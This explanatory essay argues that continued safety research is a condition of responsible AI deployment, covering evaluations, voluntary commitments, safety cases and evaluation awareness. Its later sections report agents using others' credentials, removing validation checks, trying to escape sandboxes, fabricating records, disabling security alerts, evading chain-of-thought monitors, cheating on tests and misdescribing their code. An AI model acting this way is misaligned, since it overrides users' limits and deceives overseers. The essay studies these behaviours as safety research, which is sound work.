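# Continued safety research as a condition of responsible AI deployment: what it should cover and what shapes it

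## What safety research is and where deployment begins

AI safety research is work that finds, measures or reduces harm from AI systems, including harm to society. Much of it now concerns general-purpose models, which can write text, program or operate a computer, and especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind deploy these models while many questions about their behaviour remain open. For that reason, developers, governments and scientists often say that responsible deployment requires continued research into a model's risks and effects, both before and after its release.

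How much that condition requires depends on how broadly its terms are defined. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, covers only technical research and excludes policy research. The wider definition above includes studies of how chatbots affect lonely users and how a hospital copes when its AI tools fail.

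"Deployment" can also be read narrowly, as the public launch, but a company can have its own staff use a new model before any customer sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies and governments might govern such internal use, found that in most cases "deploy" can be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use. On the broader reading, deployment means putting a model to use, whether inside the company that built it (internal deployment) or by the public (release), and it begins when employees first use the model for real work.

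### From pretraining to published weights

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), developers collect and clean a vast body of text, images and other material, then spend weeks or months processing it on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. These strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

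Researchers at this stage study what to leave out of the training data. If developers remove material on dangerous pathogens, for example, researchers need to find out whether that knowledge stays out of the model and how much legitimate biology is lost with it. Data filtering is one safeguard, a measure that prevents or limits harm from a model; others include access limits and monitoring. Casper and Mindermann rate data filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release, so a mistake made this early is difficult to repair with anything added later.

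Later training, or post-training, turns the raw model into something people can use. Developers show it worked examples, reward the outputs that human raters prefer, or reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. Part of the aim is alignment, which means making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. But because rewards are based on outputs, a model that has learned the intended goal can earn the same score as one that has learned to satisfy its graders, and researchers need a way to tell them apart. Casper and Mindermann define alignment in terms of behaviour, goals and values, but note that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour, which is the part graders can see.

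Between rounds of training, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Many compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. This assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it would elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. This ability, called evaluation awareness, can lead developers to miss a dangerous capability because the model behaves differently when tested.

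Developers also deploy models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research and development, with limited outside oversight. Casper and Mindermann report that developers use AI to oversee other AI as part of this work, including in safety evaluations. Outsiders can rarely check whether staff would notice a model in such a position acting against their instructions, or could stop it in time, because they see little of what happens inside the company. One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

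In a limited release, a company opens the model, or a product built on it, to selected testers or customers. OpenAI released its personal agents, called "dots", in stages like this. It introduced them in September 2026 for its Pro plan and some business plans. In December it extended them to the $20-a-month plan worldwide, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Price and computing capacity can explain this sequence as well as caution can.

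Where caution is the reason, researchers have to establish how much the model would help someone who wants to do harm. They can run an uplift study, which measures how much a model improves people's performance at a harmful or sensitive task, usually by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The developer may then assemble the findings into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. But the evidence is often limited. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. This uncertainty reflected the limits of the tests as much as the models' capabilities.

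General release exposes a system to far more people than testing does. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat. At that scale, a fault that affects one user in a million in a given week reaches about 1,200 people. Researchers then need to find out which harms arise in ordinary use that no test group was large or varied enough to reveal.

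A released product also keeps changing. Since their launch, OpenAI's dots have gained the ability to sign in to websites with the user's permission and, for some subscribers in the United States, to pay for purchases, with the user confirming each payment. Evidence about the September version may not hold for an agent that can spend money. The underlying model may have stayed the same, and testing it alone would miss a danger introduced by the payment function. This is why Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. Since evaluation results can depend heavily on these other components, Casper and Mindermann want evaluation reports to document them.

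Some developers go further and publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. This helps researchers and companies with small budgets. But published weights can't be recalled, and people can more easily remove the safeguards, away from any monitoring. Researchers must therefore ask before publication what the model could do if a capable adversary retrained it for harm. Answers found after publication change little for the copies already in circulation. Society then has to rely on societal resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse that nobody prevented.

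### Research, testing and compliance

A company may use a set of biology questions to detect dangerous knowledge in its models. An engineer who runs the questions on a new model is testing, because the method already exists. A scientist who investigates whether a high score predicts what a novice could achieve in a laboratory is doing research, because the result will be new knowledge. A lawyer who reports the score to a regulator is doing compliance work. All three may sit in the same safety department, and the company can truthfully say that they all work on safety.

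The boundary between testing and research moves. A routine test becomes a research problem when developers can no longer make sense of its results. Evaluation awareness causes this problem for a whole class of tests at once. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, repeating the test brings the developer no closer to an answer. Research also turns into routine testing, since a method that took years to invent becomes a standard check once others can repeat it.

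This distinction complicates the claim that deployment requires continued research, because Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They consider the science on sexual abuse material and "nudification" (generating fake nude images of real people) comparatively mature, and they see the obstacles as a lack of standardisation and adoption, and safeguards that people can remove too easily. A developer that responded to such incidents only with more research, while leaving known filters unused, would have misread the problem. Research is still needed, however, on tests that remain valid when a model recognises them, because no method for this exists yet.

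Compliance is the newest of these activities for frontier developers. Most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues observe, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. Charnock and colleagues point to periodic reports under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They propose that developers disclose the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of the models they use internally. Such reports could give outside researchers and officials facts they now lack. But their value depends on the quality of the tests behind them, and a company may fully meet its reporting duty with results from an evaluation that measures the wrong thing.

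Research staff are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), with two half-time posts making one. A count that includes people who run standard tests or prepare filings will overstate the research effort.

### How safety and ethics came to be separate fields

University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) distinguishes safety engineering, which has a long history of assuring real-world autonomous systems, from a newer community that studies the consequences of AI at least as capable as humans. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the newer community to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a superintelligent system might escape human control and destroy humanity. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement in which many regard reducing such risks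 as a moral priority.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The list of priorities that accompanied it was broad and put labour markets, law and ethics beside technical questions of verification and control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, was narrower and gave machine-learning researchers problems they could work on with ordinary experiments. Roytburg and Miller list its five problems:

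- negative side effects, where a system does damage on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, where it collects its reward through a loophole;
- scalable oversight, the supervision of work that people cannot check in full;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial without dangerous errors;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning conditions that differ from those in training.

None of this requires a belief in superintelligence, and the meaning of "safety" broadened accordingly. In the essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the British government's AI institute recalls that some colleagues adopted the phrase "AI existential safety" to restore the older, narrower meaning. He adds that when people earlier divided safety into "short-term" and "long-term", they grouped AI ethics with preventing self-driving car crashes as short-term, although the two fields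 had almost nothing to do with each other.

AI ethics had separate origins in critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers looked at systems already in use and asked whom they harmed and who was accountable. Roytburg and Miller say the two fields diagnose problems differently. A safety researcher tends to see a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to see data and institutions that carry past injustice forward, and asks whose objective it was.

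The two groups also publish in different places. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace the main ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, to 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, where much of the latest work appears as preprints and blog posts. The ethics papers they compared dealt with matters such as biased automated decisions, the lack of any way to appeal them, algorithmic management of workers and data collection without consent. The safety papers covered tampering with reward signals, collusion between AI agents and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer.

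Some of that contrast comes from the sampling. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew the ethics papers from those two conferences and most of the safety papers from a list of laboratories and individuals, and one author classified all of them by title and abstract. Even so, they found that researchers in both fields worry about systems that nobody can explain. Ethics researchers want explanations that an affected person can act on, while safety researchers want to inspect a model's internal mechanisms to monitor and control it.

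The disagreement became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training frontier systems. As Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount, critics who worked on the societal risks of AI objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored harms the industry was already causing. They objected partly because money, talent and attention spent on remote catastrophes are unavailable for people whom AI harms today. Sceptics on the engineering side reply that a demand for justice or inclusivity, however sound, often gives a developer nothing specific to change in a model. Both points have some force, but neither shows that the other side's subject is unimportant. Most researchers in each camp write papers with others in the same camp.

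Governments entered the field in the same year. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and other countries followed. The summit also led to the report that Bengio chairs. Its first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The second, in February 2026, leaves these out to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first international research agenda followed a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) summarises the meeting. The agenda's successor, in July 2026, moved a little towards the wider view of safety by adding societal resilience as a separate area of research.

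## Why continued research is argued to be a condition of deployment

The argument has no standard version. Developers, officials and scientists rely on parts of it, often without setting out the steps. In full it runs as follows:

1. Nobody can read a model's behaviour off its design, so people have to find it out by investigation.
2. Models, the tools attached to them and the uses people make of them keep changing, so old evidence expires.
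3. Those who expose others to a risk owe them evidence about it.
4. Therefore research must continue for as long as deployment does.

### How far the premises hold

A large AI model's behaviour results from weights that an algorithm set during training, so nobody can calculate it in advance as an engineer can use drawings to calculate roughly what load a bridge will bear. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short consensus paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote that developers could so far test large models only by trial and error, and that people often discover a model's unforeseen capabilities only after deployment. Anthropic gives investors a similar warning in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves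 from lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how often this happens.

The premise describes present knowledge and could weaken if researchers learn to interpret a model's inner workings. It also matters less for small models, some of which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call predictable enough to spare from heavy regulation. And a developer can respond to ignorance with caution instead of research. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, since a slightly different setting may bring it out. Decisions that depend on the ability being absent therefore need a large safety margin, and better tests allow a smaller one. A developer that gave a model to only a few trusted users could keep the large margin and do less research, so the premise matters most for companies that want to deploy powerful models widely.

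There is good evidence that safety findings go out of date. GPT-4 was not built to act on its own, yet developers soon adapted it to browse the web, run chemistry experiments and operate other software. Bengio and colleagues find in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Safety results also depend on how people use a model. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate safety benchmark under standard use, but every model tested did worse when testers used prompts designed to break its defences.

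Some safety evidence goes out of date faster than other evidence. The share of harmful requests a model refuses may change with the next update, while a finding about why people over-trust a fluent adviser may hold for several generations of models. Developers can often replace outdated evidence by rerunning the same test.

Few people in the debate reject outright the moral claim that those who create a risk owe evidence about it. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on risk management for high-risk AI, notes that governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit recognised developers' responsibility to ensure that their systems are safe. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues go further and place the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do in aviation and medical devices. They do so partly for practical reasons, since governments may be unable to build the necessary expertise quickly and developers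 know their own systems best.

Developers also have the most to gain from a favourable answer, which is why the same authors want regulators to give outside auditors deep access from the start of development. It is also not always clear who is responsible for providing the evidence. For AI agents, Casper and Mindermann describe responsibility as spread across developers, the organisations that deploy the agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects. A hospital that connects a model to its patient records creates a risk that the model's developer may never see. The premise needs a rule for dividing the duty, which the argument lacks.

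Even if all three premises hold, they establish only that somebody must keep producing evidence. That requires new research only where existing methods can't produce the evidence, such as when a model can recognise that it is being tested. The premises also don't settle how much research is needed, on what subjects, or what should happen after a bad result. A company could study its product, ignore every finding and still meet the condition as worded, so the condition protects people only if findings can change decisions about training and release.

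### The evidence dilemma

Governments and companies have to make many of these decisions before the research is complete. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

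Researchers have documented many cases of AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail, but Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remains limited. Legislators who want to act now would have to guess whether labels on AI-generated content, better detection or stricter checks by banks would prevent the most harm, but waiting for the data would mean more victims in the meantime.

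The harm done by acting too early or too late varies from case to case. Parliament can repeal a useless labelling rule, even if the firms that sell labelling tools object, but nobody can recall a model's published weights. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues judge that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early. This judgement depends on the risks they have in mind, which include an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Someone who thinks that outcome unlikely could accept their reasoning and still prefer to wait.

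One proposal is to decide in advance how to respond to new AI capabilities. Governments would adopt requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Companies would publish "if-then" commitments, which name the safety measures they will take if they find a specific dangerous capability. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what to do at each level of capability. However, if a model passes a threshold and the tests miss it, the requirement never takes effect, so this approach makes research on evaluations more urgent.

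### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first and seventh commit the companies to research into safety and risks. The eighth also commits them to support research, but on AI systems that could help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

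The first commitment, on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and companies "commit to advancing this area of research". They also promise to advance "ongoing research in AI safety", such as work on interpretability and robustness against misuse. This is close to the premise that nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its design. Because the science of testing is unfinished, companies that promise to test their models also have to promise to improve the tests.

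The seventh commitment is headed "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" and mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. In the text below the heading, companies "commit generally to" several things, including "advancing AI safety research", protecting children, and empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product).

Neither clause sets an amount, a deadline or a duty to publish. The document says companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them, but it doesn't make release depend on research. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

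The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, issued in October 2023, is also voluntary. Under its first action, organisations "should also endeavor to advance research and investment" in fields including security, fairness and interpretability. The eighth action, headed "Prioritize research to mitigate societal, safety and security risks", is firmer. Under it, organisations commit to "conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" on such risks. The subjects include democratic values, the protection of children and intellectual property. The seventh action adds research on ways to mark AI-generated content.

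The G7 code comes closer than the American text to the idea that research should continue after release, because it applies to design, development, deployment and use. Under the code, organisations should also look for vulnerabilities and misuse once a system is in use. But its list of subjects is so long that almost any safety-related study would satisfy it, and, like the American text, it sets no minimum effort.

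Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. The money would pay for work on honesty, robustness, interpretability and bias, for better evaluations and risk assessment, and for society's defences against misuse. They described the sum as comparable to spending on capabilities and justified it by the stakes, but gave no calculation to support the one-third figure.

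A fixed share of the budget is easy to state and, with open accounts, easy to check, but it is a crude measure of what a deployment requires. A small company could spend a third of its budget and still lack the means to examine a dangerous model properly. A large company could reach the target by relabelling existing work.

### What is known of compliance

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by the end of 2024, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point for each one where a company's own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%.

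These figures cover everything from watermarks to cybersecurity and provide little information about research. One of the four indicators under the seventh commitment was whether a company "advances AI safety research", but Wang and colleagues found all four exceptionally broad and difficult to judge. They gave credit for minimal constructive action, even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Only Google and Inflection could show that they empower their trust and safety teams. Since the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, a company that missed a point may have acted without disclosing it.

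The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitoring system for the G7 code. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025) gives preliminary conclusions from 20 of the organisations, on safety research among other subjects. Organisations describe their own practices and choose whether to take part, so the reports can't show what organisations that don't take part do.

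Outside graders also have too few facts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its technical research, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades rank companies but do not show whether any of them kept a research promise. Companies have also become less open since 2024. Stanford HAI reports that their average score on a transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in disclosure about computing resources and effects after deployment.

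The closest available figure to compare with the one-third proposal comes from Anthropic, which used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic called this figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. The figure covers only one company and one week, and it leaves out other research spending, such as salaries. Anthropic's draft prospectus doesn't disclose how much it spends on safety research, The Indian Express reported, so outsiders can't compare its spending with the proposed third.

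OpenAI made a more precise promise in 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligent AI, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, later said that the company had not kept the pledge. Sam Altman, its chief executive, then reaffirmed a commitment of at least 20% of computing resources to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Altman's version differs from the 2023 pledge because a fifth of the computing power a company has today is only a tenth once that power doubles, and because "safety" covers much more than the alignment of superintelligence. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept its 2023 pledge without records of how it used its computers.

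More recent promises have moved away from research. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists its four commitments, which concern internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessment and a board committee. These could improve the use of existing knowledge, but none of them is a promise to produce more.

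### Objections and replies

Some critics fear that research will replace rules. A company can appear to act on a problem by promising to study it, and a government can cite the study as a reason to wait. Casper and Mindermann support this worry by describing incidents they consider preventable with existing methods, and they conclude that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. But they write this in an agenda for more research, and research and rules are compatible. Some rules, such as a requirement to use a known filter, need no further study, though a limit on how much a model may help a novice build a weapon requires a way to measure that help. The objection shows that research is not sufficient for responsible deployment, but the argument above claims only that it is necessary.

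Safety work can also make models more capable. A technique that helps supervisors check long answers may also help the model write better ones, which leaves the developer with a stronger product to assess. Gan notes that outsiders find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, which makes any required share of safety research difficult to enforce. Anthropic's accounting rule partly addresses this, because work that serves both aims equally doesn't raise its safety figure. Giving up all such work would still be a poor response. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that the open safety problems are unlikely to resolve themselves as models improve, so without this work developers would keep building stronger models with the same gaps in knowledge.

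The charge that safety research serves as publicity has some support in the companies' commitments. The White House text gives successful products and public confidence, as well as national security, as reasons for red-teaming. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the "illusion" of significant action where a company has changed nothing. A commercial motive doesn't make a finding false, and a company that wants to look careful may pay for useful work, but the public can't tell whether a company has done such work or changed nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments, suited to each company's role, with evidence that outsiders can verify. One suggestion is that the company report, six months after the promise, what it did and, ideally, what it would not have done otherwise.

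Another objection is that some risks may become visible only when millions of people use a system, so delaying deployment for more research would also delay the evidence about those risks. Gan describes two economic models that reach different results. In a model by Acemoglu and Lensman, society learns about a technology's risks as time passes, and gradual adoption is best. In a model by Gans, people learn from adoption itself, which generally favours adopting faster. People can learn about AI's risks in both ways, so neither result applies to every risk.

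This objection counts against requiring all research to finish before release, but it supports continuing research afterwards, because use produces knowledge only if someone collects and studies the evidence. It also favours releasing in stages. Casper and Mindermann propose studying effects on mental health through real-world trials with a cautious, gradual rollout, similar to clinical trials. Learning by release is a bad method when the first serious failure could be irreversible or when the developer publishes the weights.

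Finally, people already use general-purpose AI in healthcare, science and education, and for each month a better model is delayed, those who would gain from it go without its benefits. The Center for AI Safety reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking competition law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

Gan, an economist, has tried to calculate what customers lose when a company shifts computing power to safety research. In his model, a company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and reaches an extremely capable system after 18 months. Extra computing power for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. If it comes from the customers' share, they receive less service for a while, but every new capability still arrives on its original date. If it comes from capability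 research, customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes available when that research ends.

Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world for longer to the danger from models at each level. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its computing power, so halving that power would reduce the pace only to about 71% of what it was.

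In his main case, customers give up services worth about two months of average use, and the company does most of the extra safety research early, when what it learns can protect against more of the future danger. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These probabilities and the rate at which safety research reduces them come from an assumed scenario, so a government can't use them to judge how dangerous AI is. But in the model, more safety research need not delay any release if customers accept less service in the meantime.

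According to Casper and Mindermann, uncertainty about whether AI agents are reliable and secure has become a barrier to their adoption. For example, a hospital that doesn't trust an agent with prescriptions gets no benefit from its early release.

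## How research findings permit or delay training and release

The company that builds an AI agent has to choose whether to go ahead, add safeguards or wait at several points: before pretraining, before its own staff start using the model, and before customers do. A customer such as a hospital can also turn down an agent it doesn't trust, but only later. For research to influence the company's choices, people have to describe a threat, build a test for it, compare the result with a capability threshold, test the safeguards, write a safety case and then make a decision. If any of these steps fails, a sound finding may have no effect.

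### From a threat to a decision

An agent that writes and repairs software may ignore a warning in the middle of a task and destroy something its user needed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways of looking for such faults: fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. For the audits, OpenAI gives other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents found models that had used other people's credentials and removed validation checks to finish a task. Some had tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, or had fabricated records without telling the user.

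Tests cover only the threats that someone has thought of. Infobae recounts a case in which an agent working inside OpenAI switched off security alerts. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it applied the instruction to the monitoring notices as well. A test designer would have had trouble anticipating this, which is a good reason to monitor models at work as well as test them.

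After researchers describe the threat, they turn it into tasks. They might give the agent several hundred programming jobs, place a warning somewhere in each, and have a grader mark whether the agent stopped. The score depends on how clear the warnings are, how much the agent gains by ignoring them, and what the grader counts as stopping. A fixed set of tasks is more useful for comparing models than for estimating what will happen in an office, where the warnings aren't planted.

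The company then compares the results with its thresholds. OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical for dangerous capabilities, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement (the ability to help build better AI). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the system card (the safety report published with a model) for two OpenAI models. OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the first model at that level that it had released outside the company.

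Capability thresholds cover what a model could do, not the tendencies that the warning test measures. The programming agent may have no threshold to cross, because no general rule states how often an agent may ignore a warning before its developer must hold it back. Business Standard observes that even for capabilities, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given a clear and generally accepted definition of the point at which a system becomes too capable to deploy. Crossing a threshold also does not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

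Safeguards need their own tests, preferably by people who try hard to get around them. OpenAI found that the two new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's refusals, and it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than the earlier GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But he expects monitors to lose most of their value where it matters, and he sees no plan at OpenAI to prevent this.

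The safety case has to combine these findings. Suppose tests suggest that the programming agent ignores a warning in at most 1 task in 1,000, and that a monitor catches 9 out of 10 such failures. Together, these figures imply at most 1 uncaught failure in 10,000 tasks, but only if the monitor catches the agent's real failures as reliably as it caught those in the test. If the agent tends to hide its reasoning when it ignores a warning, the monitor may miss nearly all of these failures, and the rate of uncaught failures could approach 1 in 1,000.

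The company also selects the evidence. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted this about his company's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The company's leaders make the final decision, and they can overrule objections from their researchers and advice from outside evaluators. According to Business Standard, laws in California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Officials there learn about a company's decision but do not make it. The European Union's AI Act adds duties to assess and reduce risks and to test models adversarially. None of these laws limits how quickly models can improve themselves.

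### What 3,000 clean runs can establish

Suppose the programming agent heeds the warning in each of 3,000 test tasks. An agent that ignored one warning in 2,000 would still have about a 22% chance of doing the same.

More generally, if an agent fails with probability p on each task, the chance that it gets through n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual way to set an upper limit on p is to find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

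(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the 95% upper bound. With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%, which allows for up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

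To lower the bound to one failure in a million, a company would need 3 million runs without a failure. If each task takes an hour, one copy of the agent would need about 340 years. The company can run many copies at once, but somebody still has to design enough different tasks and check the results. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much harm a failure would cause. A 0.1% failure rate may be acceptable if the agent sometimes ignores a note about formatting, but not if it could delete a hospital's backups.

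The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. A tester might reach 3,000 runs by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the agent does nearly the same thing in every run of a given scenario, the tester has in effect made 30 observations, and the bound is close to 10%.

The runs must also be representative of real use, which they are unlikely to be wherever people have a reason to make the system fail. An attacker searches for the one task in a thousand that makes the system fail and then repeats it. A failure rate over ordinary tasks therefore gives a developer little help in deciding about misuse.

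### When the model recognises the test

Test runs are also unrepresentative of real use when the model recognises them as tests, which is called evaluation awareness. Even three million such runs put no upper bound on how often the model fails in real use.

OpenAI reports that the problem grows with each generation of models, because more capable models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent replies from the tools they use, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. Infobae explains that this affects even simulations OpenAI builds from real, anonymised conversations, because models can notice that the tools are simulated. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found the ability to detect tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

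An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real situations. The test, "Respecting warnings", resembles the one for the programming agent above. The real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae, all six models did better in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well when it notices a test and worse afterwards.

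In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models also wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. If a developer had 3,000 clean runs and discarded the 84% in which the model remarked on the test, about 480 would remain, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.6%. Even those runs may mislead, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra already did this, and OpenAI's system card records more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

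Hsu and Arnesen found that whether a model recognised a test mattered less than what it thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly stated that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. A model that expects one may treat a genuine warning as a trick and ignore it, which would explain the low score.

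To check whether the guess caused the behaviour, the researchers changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose moved success rates substantially in one direction, and naming a wrong one moved them substantially in the other. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, although the study covers six models from one company and the tests match real cases only approximately.

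In an independent test, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested, which is the result people usually fear. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs with cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made hardly any difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

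Some of the model's good scores elsewhere in that test were also misleading. The grader had marked a few runs as cheating, and peralice first thought the grader was wrong because the model's own account of its work sounded honest. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed what its code did.

Results like these can't settle a release decision. Suppose a company releases an agent only if it heeds warnings in at least half of the test tasks. The agents in the OpenAI study would fail, with an overall success rate of 46.1%. They would pass at 61.3% if the company counted only the runs in which the model correctly identified the purpose, but fail badly at 22.8% if it counted only those in which the model suspected an attack. Every model also scored higher in real use than in the test. All of these figures are correct, and the company would have to decide which of them best matches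 its intended use.

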